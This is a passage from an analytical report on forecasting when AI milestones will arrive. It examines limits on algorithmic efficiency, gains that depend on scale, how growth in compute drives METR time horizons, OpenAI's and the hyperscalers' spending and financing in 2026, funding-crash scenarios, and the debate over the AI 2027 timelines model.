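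The value of r affects the date of the Automated Coder less than these results suggest. Under the long-run rule in the first section, halving the growth of research effort eventually halves the growth of efficiency, whether r is 0.4 or 3.6. The value becomes important once AI supplies much of the effort, because improvements in AI then speed up further AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026. For it to do so, a one-point rise in AI ability, measured by an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since the first coding agents is 9%, though it has been increasing.

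### A final ceiling

No algorithm will let a pocket calculator match a human expert, so algorithmic efficiency must have some maximum. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI first fully automates AI research, software efficiency will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below that maximum.

They built the range from two parts. They assumed that the first AI to automate AI research would take 10^28 operations to train, against about 10^24 for a person's learning. That makes it 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, and they widened this to between 2 and 6 because both figures are uncertain. They then listed ways in which an AI could learn more efficiently than a brain does:

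| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data for the brain's size | 10x to 100,000x |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3x to 10x |
| Learning from better material | 3x to 300x |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Combining and extending the traits behind differences in human ability | 3x to 10x |
| Using a better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3x to 30x |
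| Coordinating better than people can through language | 3x to 10x |

The first row comes from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far less than the rule calls for. Multiplying the low ends of all seven rows gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some of the rows overlap, so they cut it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first part gives a total of 6 to 16.

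Most of this is guesswork, as they say. Nobody has measured any of the seven gains, they attach a "maybe" to several, and the rule behind the largest one describes language models and may not apply to brains. The total is also far beyond the largest gain in the historical record they cite, which was about 2 orders of magnitude in three years. Still, the exercise supports the view that the ceiling is probably not close. *GATE*'s default limit of 4 or 5 orders of magnitude, counted from the start of its simulation, is stricter than even the low end of this range, which counts only the gains that remain after AI has automated AI research.

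In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. A ceiling can therefore end an acceleration long before software gets near it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 and the acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling. That is after 1 order of magnitude of efficiency gains if the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude away, and after 2.7 if it is 16 away.

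#### When a ceiling changes the date

For a timeline forecast, what counts is how much of the remaining room the milestone uses up. Suppose that efficiency now grows by g orders of magnitude a year and that its growth rate falls in a straight line to zero at a ceiling K orders of magnitude away. (*GATE* uses the same rule.) A gain of G orders of magnitude then takes

t = −(K/g) × ln(1 − G/K)

years. The table applies this to the growth rate in the first section's example, 0.48 orders of magnitude a year.

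| Gain in efficiency (orders of magnitude) | No ceiling | Ceiling 10 away | Ceiling 4 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 4.2 years | 4.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 6.3 years | 7.4 years | 11.6 years |

Under this rule, the proportional delay depends only on G/K, the share of the room used. Using a tenth adds 5% to the time, a quarter adds 15%, half adds 39% and three-quarters adds 85%.

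The effect on the milestone is smaller, because training compute keeps growing even if algorithmic progress slows. In the first section's example, a ceiling 10 orders of magnitude away moves the milestone from 4.8 years to 5.1, and a ceiling 4 orders away moves it to 5.5. But if the milestone needs 10 orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of 5, the 4-order ceiling delays it by 2.7 years, from 9.7 to 12.4.

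A ceiling on algorithmic efficiency is therefore worth modelling when reaching the milestone would use up more than about a quarter of the remaining room for improvement. This is likely for superintelligence and for the late tail of most forecasts. It is unlikely for the median date of an Automated Coder unless the ceiling is as close as *GATE* assumes, and uncertainty about today's growth rate matters more for that date.

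Parts of a training system can reach their own limits much sooner than the whole. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already use 50% of the chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, if training requires two processes that each use half the compute, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. AI is likely to improve some parts, especially those where a computer can check the result, much faster than others. Efficiency could then rise in spurts that fade after a factor of two or so, even if the final ceiling is many orders of magnitude away. A forecaster who extrapolated one of these spurts would predict too early a date.

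### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in language models' algorithmic efficiency. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Together they gave a 7.9x gain over the kind of model used before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x. Including published estimates for improvements they did not test brought the total to about 76x, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

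They then trained models of two designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all current language models, and the LSTM is the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Improvements made to the Transformer after 2017 showed no such pattern, since a Transformer without them gained from extra compute about as fast as a modern one.

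A second gain that depends on scale came from better advice about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Before the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the standard recommendation led developers to train models that were too large on too little text. The share of compute this wastes is small in small training runs and grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer contributes a 352x gain, the new rule 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, which multiply to about 3,360x. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of the gain depends on scale. For a run of 10^16 operations, the gain from algorithmic progress might be only about 20x.

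One invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. If developers increase training compute about fourfold a year, a Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new. If the baseline is an ordinary Transformer instead, measured progress over the same period is zero. A steady rise in measured efficiency may therefore reflect growth in compute.

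#### How far to trust the result

The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM that the researchers trained, so small changes in the fitted curves make a large difference to it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in the abstract for a 2026 conference, gave the total as 6,930x, about twice the later figure. The share that depends on scale was close to 90% in both versions, and it remained a majority when the researchers changed the gap between the two designs' curves by 25% in either direction. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is therefore more robust than any of the multipliers.

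Epoch AI accepted that scale dependence explains part of the measured progress but doubted that it explains all of it. AI improved considerably in the year before Epoch's February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale dependence does. The experiments also cover nothing after 2023, so they miss most of the progress from reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can strengthen what worked. However, it found no conclusive evidence for this.

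The same article points out that the 88% could be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2x from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Two other studies put it at 7x and 20x in larger runs, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. The advantage from data filtering may instead shrink as runs get larger.

Other work supports the importance of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances and found that the largest took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes a 7.5x gain to algorithms that all developers share, compared with nearly 5,000x growth in compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* adds that many changes to model design barely improved efficiency but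 kept very large training runs from failing. Such changes would not help a company whose runs have stopped growing.

#### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Using an earlier version of the results, Forethought calculated that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of the progress at constant compute came from the Transformer, and a forecaster can't count on another invention with as large an effect.

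The ratio of 7 to 13 is almost the same as the ratio of 9 to 16 that Davidson and Houlden had used to reduce r for fixed hardware, based on separate evidence from computer vision. Their median therefore needs little further correction for scale dependence, but estimates of r without this adjustment are probably too high. After examining the evidence, Epoch AI considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than it had before, but still possible.

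Forethought considers that scale dependence could also make future progress faster than past progress. Each increase in compute may make it possible to find or use new algorithms, and those that become available at 10^32 operations could be more numerous or more valuable than those at 10^27. Progress on smaller runs could therefore lead forecasters to overestimate or underestimate future progress. This is a reason to widen a forecast, but it doesn't determine the median.

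#### Why spending on compute matters twice

Because the gains from some algorithms grow with scale, algorithmic progress depends on spending in two ways. If developers stop enlarging their training runs, the gains from their existing algorithms stop growing. They also find it harder to discover new algorithms, because a method that works only at large scale looks unremarkable in a small test.

The table shows how the date changes with the share of efficiency growth that depends on the size of training runs, using the earlier example in which compute growth halves after year 2. The rest of efficiency growth continues unchanged.

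| Share of efficiency growth that depends on scale | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Half | 6.6 |
| 88% | 7.4 |
| All | 7.7 |

The estimate that 88% of efficiency gains depend on scale covers 2012 to 2023. Half may be a better guess for the present, because much recent progress has come from data. If compute stopped growing, the difference would be even greater. Under the 88% estimate, efficiency growth would then fall from 3x a year to about 1.14x.

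The last row gives the same date as the research equation does when experiment compute slows along with training compute, because efficiency growth halves in both cases. A modeller who wants to include both mechanisms has to divide past efficiency growth between them before projecting either, as with data. Otherwise, the model will count the same gains twice. After this division, both parts slow down together and the result is still 7.7 years.

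A separate scale term therefore adds little to a model that already contains the research equation, unless training and experiment compute stop rising and falling together. For example, a company short of money might protect its experiments by holding its training runs at their present size. The research equation alone would then predict that algorithmic progress continues at its old pace, but adding a scale term could remove most of that predicted progress.

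## How much would a funding downturn delay AI progress?

A funding shortage slows both training and algorithmic research. To express the delay in years, a forecaster has to estimate how strongly AI's abilities depend on compute, and how far and for how long compute growth would fall. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published a formula for how strongly abilities depend on compute and applied it to OpenAI's spending plans.

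### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

The derivation starts from the observation that METR's 50% time horizon and the compute that developers used for research and training each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. To estimate that compute, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025, leaving out the compute that serves customers. To convert dollars into operations, they had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

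They then assume that the time horizon, H, depends only on effective compute:

H = F(A × C)

They assume nothing about the function F except that it is smooth. Whatever its shape, the growth rates satisfy

growth rate of H = ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. By the first section's long-run rule, A grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute, E. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of total research compute, R = C + E, then C, E and R all grow at the same rate, and

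growth rate of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R

The time horizon H and research compute R both grew steadily, and λ/β is a constant, so ε must have been constant too. ε is constant only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

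Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45. With λ/β at 0.95, a tenfold increase in research compute eventually multiplies the horizon by about 7.7. A tenfold increase in training compute with unchanged algorithms would multiply it by only 2.8, so better algorithms account for nearly half of the horizon's growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

The two observations can't establish that compute causes the growth. Staff, revenue and datasets also grew steadily over much of the period, and the same derivation would work with any of them in place of compute. Changing compute while holding everything else fixed would give better evidence.

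### The check on Llama and Qwen models

Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, come close to that experiment. Each family comes in several sizes, and its developers used nearly the same training methods for every size. If ε is constant, plotting log horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from the models' benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points. Each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level in the fit, and a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (shared-slope R² of 0.906).

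The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the amount that compute-optimal training would have needed to reach the same error. This correction raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the researchers don't consider it decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. The number of points also overstates the evidence, since several can come from the same model.

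More seriously, the check covers only half of the theory. It estimates ε with algorithms held fixed, so it provides no evidence that algorithmic progress would slow if experiments slowed. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about a quarter instead of a half.

Including human researchers makes less difference, because OpenAI's staff grew much more slowly than its compute and so contributed little to the past trend. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But the calculation covers only human staff. If AI does a growing share of the research, labour could grow far faster than 1.6x a year and make up for more of the lost compute.

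### The delay under OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending after 2030 would keep growing at the rate in the forecast's last year, and that the computation each dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

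| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. At seven months per doubling, going from a week of work (40 hours) to a month (167 hours) takes about 1.2 years. The slowdown adds another two years to that step, which implies that the horizon then grows at less than 40% of its old pace. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given date, so it has even more growth left to make once the slowdown begins.

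The flattening could make the delays much longer. When the researchers let ε fall as compute increases, the R² rose to 0.972 and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, each milestone needs more compute and so arrives later in the slow period. A slight bend in 30 data points therefore adds five years to the delay, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure in the table.

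The four-year delay in reaching a one-month horizon assumes that algorithmic progress slows. If it continued at its old rate, the delay would be a little over one year by the same arithmetic. The formula is also accurate only until a software intelligence explosion begins, so a forecaster who expects AI to be speeding up its own development by 2028 should not use these results to add four years to a date after that.

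### How OpenAI's plans changed in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 plan was to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, plus $100 billion on reserve capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a higher compute target of about $600 billion by 2030. By July the target was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A July presentation put it at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, although that total includes infrastructure and may cover more than the earlier ones.

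OpenAI's spending in 2026 also appears to have run well above plan. The company first expected to spend up to $19 billion on training that year (The Decoder, *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, 2025). A few months later, it expected to spend $32 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company's total computing bill for the year would be $50 billion (Quartz, 2026). These figures are all projections, since OpenAI has not published accounts for the year.

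Spending growth in the later plan still slows after 2027, however. The plan has training costs of $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Spending therefore doubles in 2027 but can grow by only about 1.3x a year after that to fit the total. In the formula, the growth rate of compute determines the pace of progress, so a higher starting level brings a one-off gain. If each dollar also buys 1.3x more computation every year, spending $32 billion instead of $19 billion is worth about one year of growth in the slow period.

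Forecasters have good reason to doubt the late slowdown in any such plan. OpenAI's forecast of its 2028 cash burn rose from $11 billion in early 2025 to $47 billion by the third quarter of that year and $85 billion by early 2026. Companies may plan cautiously for distant years and then spend more as those years approach. If so, the slowdown from 2028 partly reflects that caution, and a forecaster who takes it literally will predict too long a delay.

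One company's finances are also weak evidence of when AI will reach a milestone, because a better-funded rival may reach it first. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites quarterly operating losses of $13.5 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. If OpenAI had to cut back, its competitors could rent some of the chips it gave up.

### Longer construction times

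Compute growth can slow even when investors are willing to pay. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that larger projects take longer to build, and that investors will want to see returns from one round of expansion before funding the next.

| A developer's investment in compute | Main step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
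| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

From these estimates, Edelman and Ho conclude that the lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, though elsewhere in the article they give eight months and call four months plausible. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times the date slips to about 2035. The lead time lengthens by only 1.8 years over this 67-fold increase, but the total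 delay is larger because the longer waits add up over successive rounds.

Developers may be able to shorten the waits. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. Investors might also learn to predict the returns without waiting for a finished product. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one than they calculated.

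Whitfill and colleagues' argument applies to a developer's total compute. They think training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of that compute. They put training at about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, following Epoch AI's analysis of its 2024 spending. If total research compute grows 2.2x a year and training grows 5x, training's share rises from a tenth to about half in two years, and experiment compute grows by only 1.6x a year. A developer can therefore keep its training runs growing at the same rate for a while after its total compute slows, but this leaves less compute for experiments, which slows algorithmic progress. A forecaster who tracks only the largest training runs will notice the slowdown late.

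So far, developers have waited less than the argument assumes to see how one round of spending turns out before committing to the next. Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's annual compute spending at about $13 billion in mid-2025, so Brockman's figure of $50 billion for 2026 would be nearly a fourfold increase, although the two figures may not cover the same costs. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

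Physical delays were small in 2026. Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for the year by about 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

### The financing position in late 2026

Spending on AI infrastructure was still rising quickly in the autumn of 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for the year had risen from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion, and he considers a trillion dollars likely in 2027. That would be only about 37% more than in 2026. Whitfill and colleagues' formula depends on the growth rate, so compute growth could slow without any company cutting its budget.

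The four companies were also running out of spare cash. Their free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was about $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down 70% in a year. It was negative for the quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day at the end of October, partly because of the spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

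The largest cloud companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Counting leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well, the Bank puts these companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

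The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. Investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly since July, but with limited effects on other markets. The warning covers how much damage a downturn would do and how far it would spread, but gives no probability that a forecaster could put into a model.

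OpenAI depends more on outside money than the cloud companies do. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In December, it was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its plan from early 2026 was to burn $25 billion and $57 billion, so the two-year total has barely changed, but OpenAI needs much more of the money sooner.

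Whether the plan holds depends on revenue. OpenAI's July presentation projected revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, which requires growth of nearly 1.8x a year. If revenue grew 1.4x a year instead, OpenAI would take in about $370 billion less over the five years, more than the $278 billion of cash it expected to burn over that period. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) describes revenue as stagnant late in the year and reports that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion.

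### The case for continued growth to 2030

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded that compute could keep growing at its past rate until 2030, with investment as the largest uncertainty. By then, the cluster for the largest training run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US output in 2025. Epoch argued that developers' revenues had been roughly tripling each year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. It also pointed out that companies were already paying for the next generation of clusters, which would keep compute growing at its past rate until 2028.

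The 2026 figures support part of this case. A $200 billion cluster, which looked extreme in 2025, is less than a third of what four companies planned to spend in 2026. OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of $36 billion would be 2.8 times its 2025 revenue, close to Epoch's trend. The evidence for 2029 and 2030 is much weaker, because it depends on revenue that developers have not yet earned. Epoch says the trend could break if AI stopped improving much, because companies might decide that large training runs were no longer profitable and concentrate on selling the models they already had.

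*AI in 2030* and Edelman and Ho's article disagree less than they seem to. The projection of continued growth in *AI in 2030* is mainly about the largest training runs, while Edelman and Ho's lead-time argument is about a developer's total compute. Both allow training runs to grow quickly for another year or two after 2025. Their disagreement begins around 2028, when today's construction contracts run out and developers can no longer enlarge training runs much by taking compute from experiments.

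### A gradual slowdown and a sudden shock

Whitfill and colleagues modelled a gradual, permanent slowdown. A financial crash could cause a sharper but temporary one, which would affect a forecast differently. In the table below, both kinds of slowdown begin in two years and halve the pace of progress, including algorithmic progress, but the temporary one lasts only three years, after which progress returns to its old pace.

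| Arrival without a slowdown | Permanent slowdown | Three-year shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 5 years | 8 years | 6.5 years |
| 10 years | 18 years | 11.5 years |

A three-year funding shock can delay a milestone by at most 1.5 years, however far away the milestone is. A permanent slowdown causes a longer delay the further away the milestone is. A forecaster who expects the milestone in the 2030s should therefore worry more about whether investment can keep growing than about a temporary shock.

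To put a probability on the shock, suppose that a crash has a 10% chance of starting in any given year. (The figure is illustrative, and even *GATE*'s investor-uncertainty option has no way to represent a credit crunch.) The chance of at least one crash within five years is

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

If a crash would delay progress by 1.5 years and only one can happen, the expected delay to a milestone five years away is at most the 0.41 probability of a crash in that period × 1.5 years, or about 0.6 years. The expected delay is slightly lower because a crash in the fifth year would come too late to have its full effect.

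As in the first section's example, the median doesn't move, because there is a 59% chance of no crash, but the 90th percentile moves by the full 1.5 years. The median would start to move if the yearly chance of a crash rose above about 13%. Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several derailments also need to distinguish events that stop progress from those that only delay it.

#### How severe the example is

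Compute growth could halve for three years without a fall in spending. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.3x a year and that a dollar buys about 1.3x more computing power each year. If annual spending on chips stopped rising for three years, the stock would still grow almost fourfold, compared with twelvefold on the old trend, because companies would keep adding chips to those they already had. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is 55% of normal growth, close to the halving in the example.

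| Annual spending on chips during the three years | Delay if compute growth recovers at once | Eventual delay if only spending growth recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops rising | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Falls by half and stays there | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |

(These figures ignore chips that wear out, and assume that progress follows the stock of compute as in Whitfill and colleagues' formula.)

The middle column is optimistic because, after three years of flat spending, companies would have to more than triple their purchases in one year to get the stock growing at 2.3x again. In the last column, spending resumes its old rate of growth from its new, lower level, which seems more plausible after a crash. A 41% chance of a crash that causes a 2.9-year delay gives an expected delay of up to 1.2 years, twice the figure in the example. The 0.6-year ceiling therefore holds only for a mild downturn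 with a quick recovery.

#### When the delay would begin

Long construction times also postpone the effects of a crash. Companies would probably finish many of the data centres they had already started, so compute might stay on trend for a year or two after investors withdrew. If the lag is two years, only crashes in the first three years can delay a milestone five years away, and the expected delay in the mild example falls from about 0.6 to 0.4 years. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would hardly change.

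This protection depends on companies keeping their commitments. Google and Microsoft can fund theirs from other businesses, but OpenAI's partners are building data centres in expectation of revenue that OpenAI has yet to earn. If lenders, builders and chip suppliers all depend on the same few customers, as the Bank of England fears, a crash could stop projects halfway.

The probability of a crash also depends on AI progress. Investors are most likely to withdraw if new AI models disappoint them, which would probably mean the milestone was further away than the forecaster thought. A forecasting model that samples crashes and the difficulty of the milestone independently will produce too few scenarios with both a crash and a difficult milestone, so it will underestimate the probability of very late dates. If AI comes close to automating research, revenue and investment are likely to be growing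 quickly, so a crash is least likely in the scenarios that produce the earliest dates.

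## Is it better to model each constraint or to widen the uncertainty?

To model a funding crash, a forecaster has to choose its yearly probability, its depth and the speed of recovery, with little evidence for any of them. Widening the spread of dates avoids making these choices, or at least writing them down. In 2025 the AI Futures Project and its critics argued about whether writing down such choices does more good than harm. An older argument concerns forecasts that multiply the probabilities of many conditions, which can go badly wrong even when each number looks reasonable.

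### What explicit terms are good for

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defends modelling mainly as a way of showing one's reasoning. Its forecasters prefer to weigh their many considerations "transparently and explicitly, as opposed to implicitly and all in our head". Readers who doubt a number can change it on the project's website and see how the forecast date changes.

Writing down numbers also helps people find where they disagree. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), written with Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo recalls strongly disagreeing with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Looking into the details, he found that Sanders's median estimate of the compute needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which he thought was far too high. If both had published only a date and a wide spread, they would have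 had nothing so specific to argue about.

Forecasters can update an explicit model by changing its inputs when new evidence arrives. With Davidson's settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave a median date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and entering the newer figures moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster with a wide spread around 2040 would also have noticed the fast progress, but would have had to guess how many years earlier to make the forecast.

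Constraints can also have a common cause. Suppose that shortages of data, ideas and money each have a 30% chance of delaying a milestone by a year. If the three are independent, the median delay is one year and the 90th percentile is two. But if all three would occur together, because of a single disappointing generation of AI models, there is a 70% chance of no delay and a 30% chance of a three-year delay. The average is 0.9 years either way, but the median drops to zero and the 90th percentile rises to three years. A forecasting model captures this only if it explicitly links the constraints, and Epoch AI's 2023 model did not link spending and algorithms.

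Explicit terms also let a government compare policies. In the first section's worked example, suppose a rule halves the growth of training compute after year 2. If the rule limits only the size of training runs and algorithmic progress is unaffected, the milestone arrives in 5.9 years. If it limits the supply of chips, experiments also slow down, and the milestone arrives in about 7.7 years. A forecast that allows for slowdowns only by widening its uncertainty gives the same answer for both policies.

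### When guesses look like knowledge

In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who writes under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. In it, titotal argued that models need a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on them, and that this one had neither. Its simulations and graphs could make guesses look like rigorous research, and titotal had seen people make life decisions because of the model.

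One of the disputed guesses was d, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If the first doubling takes t months, infinitely many doublings take

t / (1 − d)

months. The old model's central values were 4.5 months for t and 0.9 for d, which give 45 months before any speed-up from AI research. Today's time horizon does not appear in the formula. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would therefore reach an infinite horizon as soon as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

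Lifland and his colleagues answered that nobody should change the horizon by itself. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter horizon is at an earlier point on the curve, where each doubling takes longer, so t has to rise too. This is a fair reply, but it means a reader who changes only one setting on the website may get a meaningless date.

Even with the reply, d is still a guess. Lifland later estimated how hard various jumps in time horizon are, without looking at what his answers implied for d. They implied a d of about 0.93 when he compared jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared weeks with years. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the formula gives 64 months for 0.93 and 15 months for 0.7, a difference of about four years. He chose 0.92 for the new model, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly.

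titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and his colleagues liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

They also accepted that the model contained mistakes, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting a bug titotal found moved the median arrival date for the superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections, including a few of the team's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

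If a forecast's median moves by more than two years when outsiders check the work, it was weak evidence, however detailed the simulation. But the outsiders could check it only because the forecasters had published their assumptions and code. A forecaster who picks a wide spread by instinct may make equally large mistakes that nobody can find.

#### Whether to act on a flawed model

titotal declined to offer a rival model, expecting that precise yearly forecasts would only cement overconfidence, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with the recommendation but thought it hard to follow without numbers. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on AI timelines whether or not they write down a probability, because the degree costs a great deal now and pays off over decades.

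Very different distributions can also express extreme uncertainty. Spreading the probability evenly over the next 1,000 years gives a 1% chance of arrival within ten years. Giving even a little weight to the forecasts of AI company executives, many of whom expect it within a few years, gives a much higher chance. A forecaster who widens the spread still has to choose its shape, and that choice is as much a guess as d was.

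Another reader defended acting on flawed models because doing nothing is also a bet. A different reader replied that a bad model can be worse than none, giving the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity before critics found a spreadsheet error in it. A more practical suggestion was to combine many models, including some in which progress stalls, and give little weight to any one of them. The disagreement between the models then helps determine how wide the forecast's range should be. The range will still be too narrow if the models share a mistaken assumption. They might share one about data, since most of them treat it as part of algorithmic efficiency.

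### Constraints that are already in the trend

METR's seven-month doubling time already reflects whatever held AI back between 2019 and 2025. Suppose chip shortages slowed progress by 10% throughout those years (an invented figure). If the shortages continue at the same severity, the doubling time stays at seven months. A modeller who adds a chip-shortage term that cuts growth by another 10% gets a doubling time of 7.8 months and predicts a one-month time horizon nearly five months too late. Five such terms would stretch the doubling time to almost 12 months and make the forecast about two and a half years too late.

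To avoid this, the modeller can include only the expected change in a constraint. A term for chips would then have no effect unless shortages became better or worse than in the past. Alternatively, the modeller can fit the whole set of equations to past data with the constraint included, as Lifland did when he set the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

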